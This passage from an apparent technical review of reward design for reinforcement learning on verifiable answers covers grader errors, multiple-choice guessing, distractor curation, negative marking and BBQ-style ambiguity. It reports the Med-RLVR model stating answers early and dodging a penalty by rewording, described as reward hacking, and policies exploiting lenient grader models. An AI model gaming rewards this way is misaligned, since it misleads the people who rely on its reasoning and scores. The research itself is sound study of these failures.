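The first row shows a serious fault in relative tolerance, which accepts wrong integers when the key is large. With a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, a key of 10,000 allows a difference of 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, so 10,001 passes. A key of 9,000 allows a difference of only 0.9, so no other integer passes. A key of 50,000 allows a difference of 5, so ten wrong integers pass.

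In Xin's audit, the cascade with this tolerance rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers for keys below 10,000 and accepted all 206 for larger keys. Its average error rate of 16% therefore depends only on the proportion of large keys in the test. The other three configurations rejected every off-by-one answer.

A simple remedy is to require an exact match when the answer key is a whole number and apply the tolerance otherwise. Model graders can also distinguish neighbouring integers. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b graded 273 constructed answers to AIME and MATH problems. It rejected all 36 off-by-one integers and accepted every harmless variation in notation, punctuation or leading zeros. Its only mistakes were accepting three of the 60 empty answers, which a one-line check for empty answers would have caught.

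### Why some datasets use only integers

Integer answers avoid most of these problems, so some dataset designers rewrite questions to have them. AIME answers are already integers from 0 to 999. DAPO used a language model to rewrite other competition problems so that their answers are integers too.

For example, suppose the original answer is (3 + √5)/2. The new question states that the answer has the form (a + √b)/c and asks for a + b + c. The answer key becomes 10, so comparing text is enough.

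The new question must specify the form precisely, because (6 + √20)/4 is the same number but would give 30. Some wrong answers, such as (2 + √5)/3, now match because they also give 10. Since the policy always ends with an integer, it gets no practice giving an expression, an interval or a list as its final answer.

### Error rates on fixed sets of responses

Researchers measure a grader's errors by comparing its verdicts on a fixed set of responses with more reliable verdicts. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. A grader that rejects 10% of correct answers has a recall of 0.90.

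Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 responses from several models. GPT-4o provided the reference verdicts by comparing each response with the answer key. Two people checked 1,000 of its verdicts, including some on science questions, and closely agreed with it (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

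They then tested three rule-based graders, including Math-Verify. Gupta and Joshi summarise the results as a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics. Recall fell to 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions. An accepted answer was almost certainly correct, but the graders rejected around half of the correct answers to science questions.

Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult questions that only those models can solve, which tend to have more complicated answers. A grader that works well for a weak policy may therefore miss more correct answers as the policy improves.

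Cai and colleagues compared the two types of grader on MATH-500. According to Gupta and Joshi, the rule-based grader produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while the model-based grader produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

The effect depends on how many answers are correct. If these rates apply separately to correct and wrong answers, and a policy gives 20 correct and 80 wrong answers, the rule-based grader accepts about 18 correct answers and no wrong ones. The model-based grader accepts about 17 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, so most of its rewards go to wrong answers.

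Model-based graders can also be too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong responses in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong responses in that test were synthetic, so the reward model may accept a larger share of a real policy's mistakes.

### An audit that needs no judge

Xin's audit started from the answer keys, so it did not need a more reliable grader. It rewrote 4,990 keys in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop. A grader that rejects one of these rewrites has therefore made a false negative. The audit also included rewrites that do change the meaning, such as the off-by-one answers, and collected 307,420 verdicts in all.

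The table shows how many of the equivalent rewrites each configuration accepted. The last column leaves out 2,000 keys that Xin created to cover rare types of answer.

| Configuration | Accepted, all keys | Accepted, dataset keys only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeekMath's text cleaner | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Text, numbers, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 84.1% |
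| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 57.5% |

The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a reader who knows only that a study used Math-Verify knows little about how it graded answers. The text cleaner no longer leads when the created keys are excluded. The overall percentages are also not quite comparable, because Xin scored each configuration only on the types of rewrite it was designed to handle.

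The second configuration's only failures on equivalent rewrites were crashes, which need a different fix from wrong verdicts. Changes to whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default Math-Verify configuration's failures. That share is inflated because such changes made up half of the configuration's test, but it rejected 37.2% of them and only about 3% of the other rewrites.

Policies produce these rewrites in different proportions, so the percentages don't estimate the errors during training. For example, a model rarely puts a full stop inside the box. This probably helps explain why Math-Verify did better on the real responses that Huang and colleagues collected.

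### TinyV: a second check for rejected answers

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of a rule-based grader's rejections were mistakes. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model generated four responses to each of the more than 250,000 problems in the paper's version of Big-Math. The grader, Prime Verifier, rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer.

Xu and colleagues then used two larger language models to check the rejected answers. They counted an answer as a false negative only if both models labeled it correct. Of the rejected answers, 87,000, or 38.5%, met this criterion. They checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

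The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although *TinyV*'s abstract describes it as a share of all responses. The grader must have rejected a much smaller share of the correct answers. There were about a million responses, four to each of 250,000 problems. If every response that wasn't rejected was accepted and correct, the grader rejected 87,000 of roughly 861,000 correct answers, or about 10%, which is close to the 10.4% on MATH-500. Responses without a box would make the true figure somewhat higher.

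The most common cause was ordinary language in the key or the answer, such as "odd" for "any odd number of participants". Formatting came second. Notation came third, as when the answer was k < −5 and the key was the interval (−∞, −5). Some of the listed categories are debatable, since they include rounding 1.27% to 1.3%, which a strict teacher might well mark wrong.

Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to catch correct answers that a rule-based grader rejects. They used 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong, including real rejections and synthetic variations. TinyV reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns "True" or "False". It runs only after the rule-based grader has rejected an answer, and it added about 6% overhead to training. A version that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict performed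 about as well, but training took 54 hours instead of 19.

Xu and colleagues tested TinyV by training two models with GRPO on 5,000 Big-Math problems that had produced false negatives. A third run for each model used Prime Verifier and 5,000 problems from DeepScaleR, a dataset whose answers are easy to check. For one of the tests, HardVerify-Math, they selected 250 questions whose answers are hard to grade. The scores are percentages.

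| Model and test | Big-Math, Prime Verifier | Big-Math, with TinyV | DeepScaleR, Prime Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OlympiadBench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HardVerify-Math | 62.7 | 69.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 78.0 |
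| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 48.2 | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 37.0 | 36.1 |

TinyV clearly helped on HardVerify-Math, raising the first model's score by 10.0 points and the second's by 6.4. On the other three tests, the average gains were 0.2 and 1.6 points. Most of the 1.6-point gain came from the AMC, a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, where the difference in scores amounts to four questions. The experiment also favoured TinyV, because all the training problems had already produced false negatives.

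False negatives probably slow learning mainly by hiding successes on hard questions. In a separate experiment early in training, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong in 50% of the groups, while the larger models did so in only 35%. In the 15% of groups that account for the gap, the policy had solved the problem at least once, but every response received the same reward, so GRPO had no difference to learn from.

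The DeepScaleR runs suggest that training only on answers that are easy to check has a disadvantage. They scored 5.6 and 6.8 points lower on HardVerify-Math than the Big-Math runs with the same grader, while the differences on MATH-500 were much smaller. DeepScaleR and Big-Math may also differ in topic and difficulty, so the form of the answers might not explain the whole gap.

### When the key is wrong or incomplete

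Comparing answers more accurately does not help if the answer key is wrong. If the key to the clip problem were 96, the reward would go to the two responses that did not account for the word "half" instead of the two correct ones.

Xu and colleagues found three questions with wrong answer keys while checking for false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report higher error rates in other kinds of data, with errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in about 20% of the PRM800K labels, which mark whether individual steps in mathematical solutions are correct. Neither figure measures how often numeric keys are wrong.

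A correct key can be less exact than a model's answer. One HardVerify-Math question asks how long two people need to finish a job together if they would take 12 and 14 days separately. The exact answer is 84/13 days, but the key is 6.46, so a strict comparison rejects 84/13.

Other keys list only some of the correct answers. If a question asks for a prime between 10 and 20 and the key is 13, then 11, 17 and 19 are also correct. The designer can store all four, or write a program that checks whether the answer is prime and in range. If a question asks for all solutions, the grader should ignore their order. But order matters for coordinates, so the dataset has to record whether it matters for each question.

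Incomplete keys and failed comparisons can also mislead researchers who study wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Zhu and Kang collected answers that a grader had marked wrong, to use as deliberately incorrect labels. Of those answers, 16.4% were actually correct.

### Strict rules or a model

A rule-based grader rarely rewards a wrong answer but rejects correct ones written in unexpected forms. A model-based grader can recognise many of these forms, but it may accept wrong answers, and a policy can learn to exploit that. TinyV runs the rules first and uses the model only on answers they reject, which seems to combine the advantages of both.

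This arrangement prevents the model from rejecting answers that the rules accept, but it does not reduce the model's false positives. A good rule-based grader rejects every wrong answer, so every wrong answer still reaches the model. In the example with 20 correct and 80 wrong answers, a model with a false-positive rate of 33.6% would accept about 27 of the wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues found that a combined grader raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%. They measured that precision on responses from a strong model, most of which were correct. The same grader could have much lower precision on a weak policy's answers to hard questions.

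The results of training with combined graders conflict. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR and added an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to Math-Verify. The average score over six mathematics tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and training took 25.7% longer. They compared the best checkpoint of each run, which can exaggerate differences between single runs.

Cai and colleagues also trained mainly on DeepScaleR and used TinyV to recheck answers that their rules had rejected. Compared with the rules alone, this lowered the average scores of three models by 1.5 to 1.8 points and raised that of a fourth by 0.4. Using a model as the only grader gave lower averages than the rules for all four, by 1.2 to 11.5 points. TinyV may have lowered most scores because DeepScaleR's answers are simple, so the rules wrongly reject few correct responses, while TinyV can mistakenly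 accept any wrong one.

For integer answers, a grader model adds little to well-tested rules. It is more useful for answers in words, intervals and scientific expressions, where rules may miss half of the correct answers. Before adding a grader model, a designer should measure its false-positive rate on the policy's own wrong answers, because good precision on a stronger model's responses can hide a high false-positive rate on the policy's.

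## What does a model learn from multiple-choice rewards?

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the difficulty of comparing answers, because a response earns a reward of 1 if it gives the letter in the key. But a policy can earn that reward without solving the problem. In the clip problem, a policy that can't do the arithmetic will rarely write 72 if the question is open-ended, but it will choose 72 a quarter of the time if it picks at random from 24, 72, 96 and 144.

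### How much of the reward goes to guesses

Suppose a policy solves a four-option question in 10% of its attempts and guesses at random in the rest. A quarter of the guesses are right, so correct guesses make up 22.5% of all attempts. The policy therefore earns a reward in 32.5% of its attempts, and 69% of those rewards (22.5/32.5) go to guesses.

| Options | Right by solving | Right by guessing | Attempts rewarded | Share of rewards that go to guesses |
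| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10% | 45% | 55% | 82% |
| 4 | 10% | 22.5% | 32.5% | 69% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 19% | 47% |
| Open question | 10% | about 0 | about 10% | about 0 |

The grader checks only the letter, so a lucky guess gets the same advantage as a real solution. On average, though, training still favours solving over guessing. If a model solves a four-option question in 10% of its responses and guesses in the rest, the mean reward in a large group is about 0.325. A solved response earns 1, which is 0.675 above the mean, while a guess earns 0.25 on average, which is 0.075 below it. The gap between solving and guessing is therefore 0.75. It is 0.9 with ten options, 0.5 with two, and 1 for an open question. Fewer options make the training signal weaker and noisier.

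Multiple-choice questions that the policy can't solve at all produce only noise. In open form, all eight answers to such a question would score zero, and GRPO would make no update. With four options, eight random guesses include both a hit and a miss about 90% of the time, and GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the right letter. These accidental updates should roughly cancel over many samples, but a policy that sees the same question on several passes through the data can also memorise the letter.

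### Guessing and elimination

Real policies rarely guess evenly, because some options look sillier than others. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, use a formula that separates random guessing from the elimination of weak distractors. If the reasoning is flawed, the probability of choosing the correct option is

(1 − λ) · s + λ/n

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the probability that flawed reasoning settles on the correct option because the distractors are unconvincing. Multiplying the result by the share of attempts with flawed reasoning gives the rate of what they call spurious rewards.

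For example, take four options and λ = 0.5. With weak distractors and s = 0.7, flawed reasoning finds the right letter 0.35 + 0.125 = 47.5% of the time. Going to ten options without changing s lowers this only to 40%. Keeping four options but using distractors strong enough to bring s down to 0.1 lowers it to 17.5%. (These values of λ and s are invented for illustration.)

In the clip problem, 96 is a strong distractor because a policy that overlooks the word "half" gets 96, chooses it and earns 0. If the distractors were 5, 31 and 4,000 instead, the same policy might pick 72, the option nearest to 96, and earn 1. The update would then reinforce the misreading.

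### From two options to ten

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of the number of options on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult questions from many academic and professional subjects. They kept 9,417 questions with ten options, 8,004 for training and 1,413 for testing. They made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the correct answer and drawing distractors at random. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on each version using GRPO with eight responses per question, and tested every trained model on all five versions. They chose Qwen2 over the newer Qwen2.5 because of the contamination concerns that also affect the work on spurious rewards.

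The table gives accuracy in percent on the shortest and longest versions of the test, and the average over all five.

| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Llama, average | Qwen2, 2-option test | Qwen2, 10-option test | Qwen2, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80.27 | 52.44 | 63.06 | 77.61 | 46.66 | 58.86 |
| 4 | 79.95 | 56.19 | 65.46 | 72.15 | 48.57 | 59.20 |
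| 6 | 79.57 | 57.87 | 66.06 | 71.17 | 49.68 | 59.08 |
| 8 | 76.76 | 58.17 | 65.89 | 67.68 | 48.37 | 57.22 |
| 10 | 76.98 | 58.61 | 65.78 | 68.68 | 50.07 | 58.75 |

Matching the number of answer options in training and testing mattered more than training on more options. Llama did best on all five versions of the test when it had trained on the same number of options, and Qwen2 did so on three. On the ten-option test, Llama scored 6.2 points lower after training on two options than after training on ten. On the two-option test, Qwen2 scored 8.9 points lower after training on ten options than after training on two. Qwen2's average score was about the same after training on two options as on ten, and Llama's levelled off from four options upwards.

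Guo and colleagues conclude that training with too few options is generally worse than training with too many. They used scores standardised within each test. In percentage points, the conclusion holds for Llama but not for Qwen2, which lost only 3.4 points on the ten-option test after two-option training. Each figure comes from a single run on 1,413 questions, so differences of about a point mean little.

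The mismatch persisted in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Training on two options raised its score by 4.3 points on the two-option test and 0.3 points on the ten-option test. Training on ten options raised its score by 1.9 points on the two-option test and 5.3 points on the ten-option test.

One probable cause is that the models learn to favor particular letters. Guo and colleagues tested them on ten-option questions whose correct answers they had spread evenly over A to J. Models trained on two-option questions, where only A or B can earn a reward, chose those two letters far too often, while models trained on ten options chose the letters almost evenly.

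A designer who knows the format of the final test can train on questions in that format. When Guo and colleagues had each model add eight distractors to every two-option question before training, the ten-option score rose from 52.4% to 56.1% for Llama and from 46.7% to 50.7% for Qwen2. Distractors from much larger models gave nearly the same scores, which suggests that the gain came from the format rather than the larger models' knowledge. A mixture of formats is a reasonable default when the test format is unknown. Training on equal shares of all five versions gave averages of 66.0% for Llama and 58.8% for Qwen2, close to the best single version for each model.

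### Strong and weak distractors

Guo and colleagues measured a distractor's strength as its share of a model's wrong answers over eight attempts at the question. If the model makes five mistakes and chooses option C in four of them, C has a strength of 0.8. They then cut the MMLU-Pro questions to two options, the correct answer and one distractor, trained models on them, and compared the models on the ten-option test.

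| Distractor kept for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest for the model in training | 49.36 | 39.87 |
| Random | 52.44 | 46.66 |
| Strongest for the model in training | 53.22 | 46.98 |
| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.13 | 46.41 |

Random guessing scores 50% on all these questions, so the differences come from the distractors. Weak distractors clearly lower the score, by 3.1 and 6.8 points compared with random ones. The evidence that the strongest distractors beat random ones is much weaker, with gains of 0.8 and 0.3 points. A distractor that DeepSeek-V3.1, a far more capable model, is likely to pick was no better than a random one, presumably because DeepSeek-V3.1 and the model being trained make different mistakes.

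With weak distractors, the share of questions that the policy answered correctly on every attempt rose quickly, so it soon had little left to learn from. Its responses also became shorter. Strong distractors kept the questions difficult for longer but did not make up for the missing options. Training with ten options still produced scores 5.4 points higher for Llama and 3.1 points higher for Qwen2.

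### Writing better distractors

Guo and colleagues turned this measure into a method called Iterative Distractor Curation (IDC), which leaves the question and the correct answer unchanged and works on the other options:

1. The model answers the question several times, and the program keeps only distractors that the model chose at least once.
2. A second model, the generator, writes candidates for the empty places. The program keeps those that attract wrong answers.
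3. Once every place is full, the generator writes a rival for the weakest distractor. The rival replaces it only if it attracts a larger share of the wrong answers.
4. After seven rounds, the program picks the version with the most working distractors. If several versions tie, it takes the one the model answers correctly least often.

They applied this to MedQA, about 10,000 four-option questions from medical licensing exams, and trained the same two models on the result. The table shows average accuracy over five medical tests, in percent, and also includes three ways of converting the questions to open-ended ones.

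| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 39.39 | 48.63 |
| Original multiple choice | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| Options removed | 40.83 | 50.46 |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89 | 50.91 |
| Rewritten as open questions by a model | 40.36 | 50.49 |
| Multiple choice with IDC | 42.62 | 51.90 |

IDC's headline gains, from 39.39% to 42.62% and from 48.63% to 51.90%, are relative to no training. Ordinary training on the original questions accounts for part of these gains, and better distractors add 1.7 points for Qwen2 and 2.5 for Llama.

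Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds and again found gains of about 3.2 points, this time over training on the original questions. But the averages they list for that training, 39.33% and 48.59%, are nearly the same as the untrained models' scores in the main results. One set of figures must be mislabeled, so we can't tell from the repetition how large the improvement is. On a test of only about 100 law questions, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 68.3% over three runs with the original distractors and 71.1% with IDC, a difference of about three answers.

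The method added little time, about an hour and a half on top of 18 to 20 hours of training. It also doesn't need a strong model to write the distractors, since the models did about as well with distractors they had written themselves.

Generated distractors can be correct. In a check of 5,000 questions, the generator produced an option equivalent to the correct answer for 222 of them, such as "Thiamine" when the answer was "Vitamin B1". A policy that chose such an option would get no reward despite being right. IDC uses a model to compare each candidate with the correct answer and discards those judged equivalent, so its rewards depend partly on how well that model recognizes equivalent answers.

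### Convert the questions or keep them?

Developers disagree about whether to train on multiple-choice questions. According to Guo and colleagues, the teams behind Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, two Chinese reasoning models, discard such questions or convert them into open-ended ones. Nemotron-CrossThink, an Nvidia project, converts suitable questions and drops those that depend on their answer options. These developers object that with so few possible answers, a model can pick the correct one by chance.

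Conversion works well for the clip problem, which is complete without its options, but badly for many questions that begin "Which of the following". One MedQA question asks for the best treatment for a pregnant woman with a urinary infection and offers five antibiotics and "None of the above". The correct answer is nitrofurantoin. Without the list, a policy could reasonably name an antibiotic that wasn't among the options, and the grader would mark it wrong. Open answers in words also bring back the false negatives that letters avoid, and a model that rewrites questions can change their meaning.

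Guo and colleagues' main argument for keeping the options is that distractors written by experts direct the policy to plausible mistakes, which training can then discourage. Their comparison only partly supports this. With the original distractors, multiple choice did no better than conversion for Qwen2 and 1.0 to 1.5 points worse for Llama. Multiple choice did better than conversion only after IDC. Four of the five tests were also multiple choice, which favours training in that format. On PubMedQA, which they used as a short-answer test, all three converted versions beat IDC for Llama, but IDC did better for Qwen2.

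Training data can also mix multiple-choice and open-ended questions. *Lingshu* (2025), which describes a medical model for images and text, converted questions with answers of a word or short phrase to open-ended form and kept others as multiple choice, to balance the two kinds. It also cut yes/no questions, which a model can guess correctly half the time, to 5% of the 100,000 training examples.

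Others train on the original questions. Guo and colleagues cite AlphaMed, a medical model that improved this way. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, on 10,178 MedQA questions. The reward was −1 for a bad format, 0 for a wrong letter and 1 for the right one. A copy trained to imitate the correct letters did about equally well on new MedQA questions, but the model trained by reinforcement learning scored about 8 points higher on 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro. The imitating model had learned to answer without reasoning, so part of this advantage may come from the other model reasoning before it answered.

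### The right letter for the wrong reason

Zhang and colleagues also tracked how the model's reasoning changed during training. At first the model ignored the required format, then it followed the format at length, then more concisely. After that it began to open its reasoning with a statement like "The correct answer is C" and justify it afterwards. They tried to penalise this, but the model switched to other wordings that still revealed the answer early. Later it put its reasoning before the section meant for it. Some of the shortcuts remained at the end of training.

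Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking and suspect that the listed options cause it, since they had not seen reports of it in mathematics or programming. But the reward is no higher for an early answer. The habit suggests that on these questions a 3-billion-parameter model gained little from reasoning before it chose. The model also reasoned much more briefly than is usual for mathematics and never checked its work.

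*Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025), a technical report from the company TachyHealth, describes a related problem in a larger model. The 32-billion-parameter medical model was first trained to imitate worked examples, then trained with GRPO on multiple-choice questions only. It could reach the correct letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning. After GRPO, it gained 2.3 points on medical questions from MMLU-Pro and 0.2 on MedQA, but these scores don't reveal the problem because they depend only on whether the letter is right.

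Adly and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened in their model. They blame GRPO's rule-based design and suggest that PPO could do better with a reward model that judges each step. But the problem comes from the reward. PPO would reinforce the same bad reasoning if its reward checked only the answer letter, and GRPO can use a reward model too.

Guo and colleagues measured how often sampled responses earned a reward despite flawed reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the reasoning and the answer of each response, and people verified its judgments. On MMLU-Pro, the rate was 24.1% when the questions had two options and 9.5% when they had ten. On MedQA, IDC lowered the rate from 26.0% to 11.0%.

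The drop from 24.1% to 9.5% is large, but training on ten options gave Qwen2 no better average accuracy than training on two. Spurious rewards may therefore harm final accuracy less than you would expect from how common they are, which fits the earlier calculation that guesses weaken the signal without reversing it. They matter more to anyone who, like a doctor, wants to rely on the explanation as well as the answer letter.

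### What negative marking does

Examiners have long used negative marking to discourage guessing. On a question with n options, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1/(n − 1), and a blank earns 0. A blind guess then earns zero on average, whatever the number of options. With four options, for example, the penalty is 1/3, so the average is (1/4 × 1) − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0.

A test-taker who can rule out some options still gains by guessing. With two of four options left, a guess earns (1/2 × 1) − (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/3 on average. In general, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 1/n, and a test-taker who judges the chances correctly always has a favourite option with at least that chance. Negative marking therefore removes the average gain from blind guessing, but it would take a larger penalty to make a blank answer better than a well-judged guess.

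As a training reward, the rule only works if the policy may abstain. Without abstention there are two outcomes, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the penalty. With it, abstention sits 1/n of the way from a wrong answer to a correct one, which is exactly what a blind guess is worth. (Abstaining differs from choosing an option such as "cannot be determined", which is a claim about the question and may be the key.)

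In elimination scoring, the model instead picks the options it thinks are wrong. Its score is the share of distractors eliminated, or 0 if it eliminates the correct answer. In the clip problem, eliminating 24 and 144 scores 2/3, and eliminating 72, the correct answer, scores 0. This rewards partial knowledge but also raises the average score from guessing. Eliminating two of four options at random leaves the correct answer half the time, so it scores 1/3 on average, compared with 1/4 for an ordinary guess. A variant that gives 1/(n − 1) for each distractor eliminated and subtracts 1 for eliminating the correct answer lowers the average score from guessing to 0.

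### Telling models about the penalty

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested how existing models respond to such rules. It gave 31 models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (mostly college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). The prompts stated the scoring rule. The study did not train the models on these scores, so its results don't show what a policy would learn from the rule.

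Telling models about negative marking hardly changed their ranking. On ARC, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by plain accuracy, about the same as the 0.93 from rewording the ordinary prompt. Elimination scoring changed the ranking more, with a correlation of 0.80.

The models differed widely in how often they abstained. Most abstained rarely on ARC and MMLU and more often on the harder SuperGPQA. OpenAI's GPT models seldom abstained, while Cohere's Command-R+ abstained most often on all three benchmarks, which probably lowered its score. On MMLU, where every question has four options, Command-R+ answered 75.1% correctly under ordinary scoring. The same answers would have earned 75.1 − 24.9/3 = 66.8 points out of 100 under negative marking, but its actual score under negative marking was 61.8. The same calculation gives 91.7 for GPT-5, which scored 92.0. Each score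 comes from a single run, and the prompts differed, so only the Command-R+ gap is large enough to interpret.

*Check The Scoreboard* attributes the low elimination scores of some Llama models to a reluctance to rule options out. Llama-3.1-70B scored 14.2% on ARC under elimination, although it had answered 88.5% of the questions correctly. It also scored 0 when the prompt asked for a probability for each option, even though an equal split would have earned something. Unreadable output seems a likely cause of that zero, and it may also have lowered the elimination score.

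There is much less training evidence on penalties for wrong letters. Zhang and colleagues tried a reward that penalised incorrect answers and saw slightly lower accuracy and more responses that stated the answer at the start. They give no figures and don't state the size of the penalty. They already gave −1 for a bad format, so the penalty also reduced the difference in reward between a wrong answer and an unreadable one. They don't report offering the policy a way to abstain, so the experiment is weak evidence about negative marking as examiners use it.

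### Several correct options, and their order

A single-letter answer key can't record more than one correct option. For their older experiments, Sadhu and Cooper took questions from CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of colliding objects, and prepared them with a program that kept only the last correct option as the key. Of 300 test questions prepared this way, 99 had two correct options and 96 had three. If the correct options are A and C, the key is C, and a model that answers A gets no reward.

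Keeping the last correct option also moves the keys towards the end of the list. Always answering D would match the key on 52% of those 300 questions. If the training questions had a similar mix, the reward would have taught the policy to prefer D. On the 105 questions with one correct option, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy without video rose from 17.1% to 27.6% after training. The second figure is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may only have learned to give readable guesses.

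In their later experiment, Sadhu and Cooper used only questions with one correct option. A designer who wants to include questions with several correct options can accept any correct letter, but if two of four options are correct, a random guess is then rewarded 50% of the time. Requiring the exact set of correct letters lowers that chance to 1 in 15, since four options form 15 possible non-empty sets. However, the policy then gets no reward for finding only one of two correct options, so hard questions produce more groups in which every reward is zero.

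Shuffling the options, and updating the answer key to match, stops one letter from being correct more often than the others. If the order changes on every pass through the data, the policy can't earn rewards by memorising which letter is correct for a question, although it can still memorise the text of the correct option. "None of the above" has to stay at the end, and an option such as "both A and B" needs rewriting. Shuffling would not have prevented the preference for A and B after two-option training, because those questions had no other letters.

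None of these studies compares training with and without shuffling. In evaluation, *Check The Scoreboard* found that shuffling had little effect on how the 31 models ranked on ARC, with a correlation of 0.96 between the shuffled and unshuffled rankings. Individual models could still prefer certain letters, so a designer should check how often the trained policy chooses each one.

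## What should be rewarded when the context does not settle the question?

The context does not settle some questions, such as the earlier one about whether the grandmother or her grandson had trouble with the computer at the library. The answer key for such a question can say "cannot be determined", and a grader can reward that response like any other correct answer. Whether the grader should reward it depends on why the model didn't name a person.

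### Missing information, missing knowledge, missing commitment

Three different situations can produce the words "I don't know".

| Situation | Example | What would resolve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The context lacks the information | The library passage doesn't mention the computer | Another sentence in the passage |
| The model lacks the knowledge | The policy can't solve a well-posed geometry problem | A more capable model |
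| The response commits to no answer | "She sold 72 or 96 clips" | A response that chooses |

An ambiguous context is ambiguous for every reader, however capable. Missing knowledge depends on the policy and can change during training. Lack of commitment is a property of a single response and can occur even when the passage is clear and the policy could have solved the problem.

"Cannot be determined" is itself a commitment. It makes a claim about the passage, which is true of the library passage and false once another sentence says who couldn't log in. "I don't know" may make the same claim, or it may only report the model's own uncertainty. (How much confidence a model should need before it answers a solvable question is a separate problem.)

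*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects questions that a model should decline to answer definitively and sorts them into six scenarios. In "underspecified context", the passage lacks details that would make the question answerable. In "answer unknown", nobody has established the answer, so adding detail to the passage would not help. In "underspecified intent", the question itself is unclear. The other three scenarios cover false premises, subjective questions and facts that may have changed since training.

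### Paired passages and a bias score

The examples in *BBQ*, the test for social stereotypes, come in clusters of four. The library item would look like this:

| Passage | Who had trouble with the computer? | Who was comfortable with the computer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both were at the library | unknown | unknown |
| Adds that the grandson kept asking how to log in, while the grandmother helped other visitors | the grandson | the grandmother |

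Asking both questions separates a stereotype from a preference for a word. A model that answers "the grandmother" to both just favours that option, whereas one that answers that the grandmother had trouble and the grandson was comfortable is applying a stereotype about age. *BBQ* also swaps the two people and varies the order in which they appear in the passage. It draws the third option at random from ten wordings, such as "not known" and "cannot be determined", so that the result doesn't depend on how a model responds to one phrase.

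The benchmark reports accuracy separately for ambiguous and disambiguated passages. Accuracy doesn't show which wrong answers a model gives, so the benchmark also reports a bias score. Among the answers that name a person, the program takes the share that fits the stereotype, doubles it and subtracts 1. The score runs from −1 (every such answer goes against the stereotype) to +1 (every such answer fits it). For ambiguous passages, the program then multiplies the score by the error rate, because biased answers do more harm the more often they occur.

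Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous items with 60 "unknown", 30 stereotyped answers and 10 that go against the stereotype. Three quarters of the named answers fit the stereotype, so the unscaled score is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. Multiplying by the error rate of 0.4 gives a final score of 0.2. *BharatBBQ* (2025), a version for India, uses a simpler, equivalent formula. It subtracts the number of answers against the stereotype from the number that fit it, then divides by the number of ambiguous items, which gives (30 − 10)/100 = 0.2.

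Neither accuracy on ambiguous passages nor the bias score is enough alone. A model that always answers "unknown" has perfect accuracy and no measured bias on ambiguous passages, but it fails every disambiguated item. A model that picks a person at random also has a bias score near zero, but it gets every ambiguous item wrong. RoBERTa-Base, one of the original test models, chose "unknown" more often than the other models regardless of the passage, which usually raised its accuracy on ambiguous passages and sharply lowered it on disambiguated ones.

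The answer key also requires evidence about the individual in the passage, and a group average is not enough. As *BBQ* acknowledges, older people are more likely on average to have trouble hearing, so a guess based on age might be right more often than chance, but the benchmark still counts it as wrong. Human annotators didn't always agree with the key at first. Told that an overweight person and a thin person were discussing their new diets, many named the overweight person when asked who fails at dieting. The developers rewrote such items until at least four of five annotators chose the intended answer.

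### Three possible rewards

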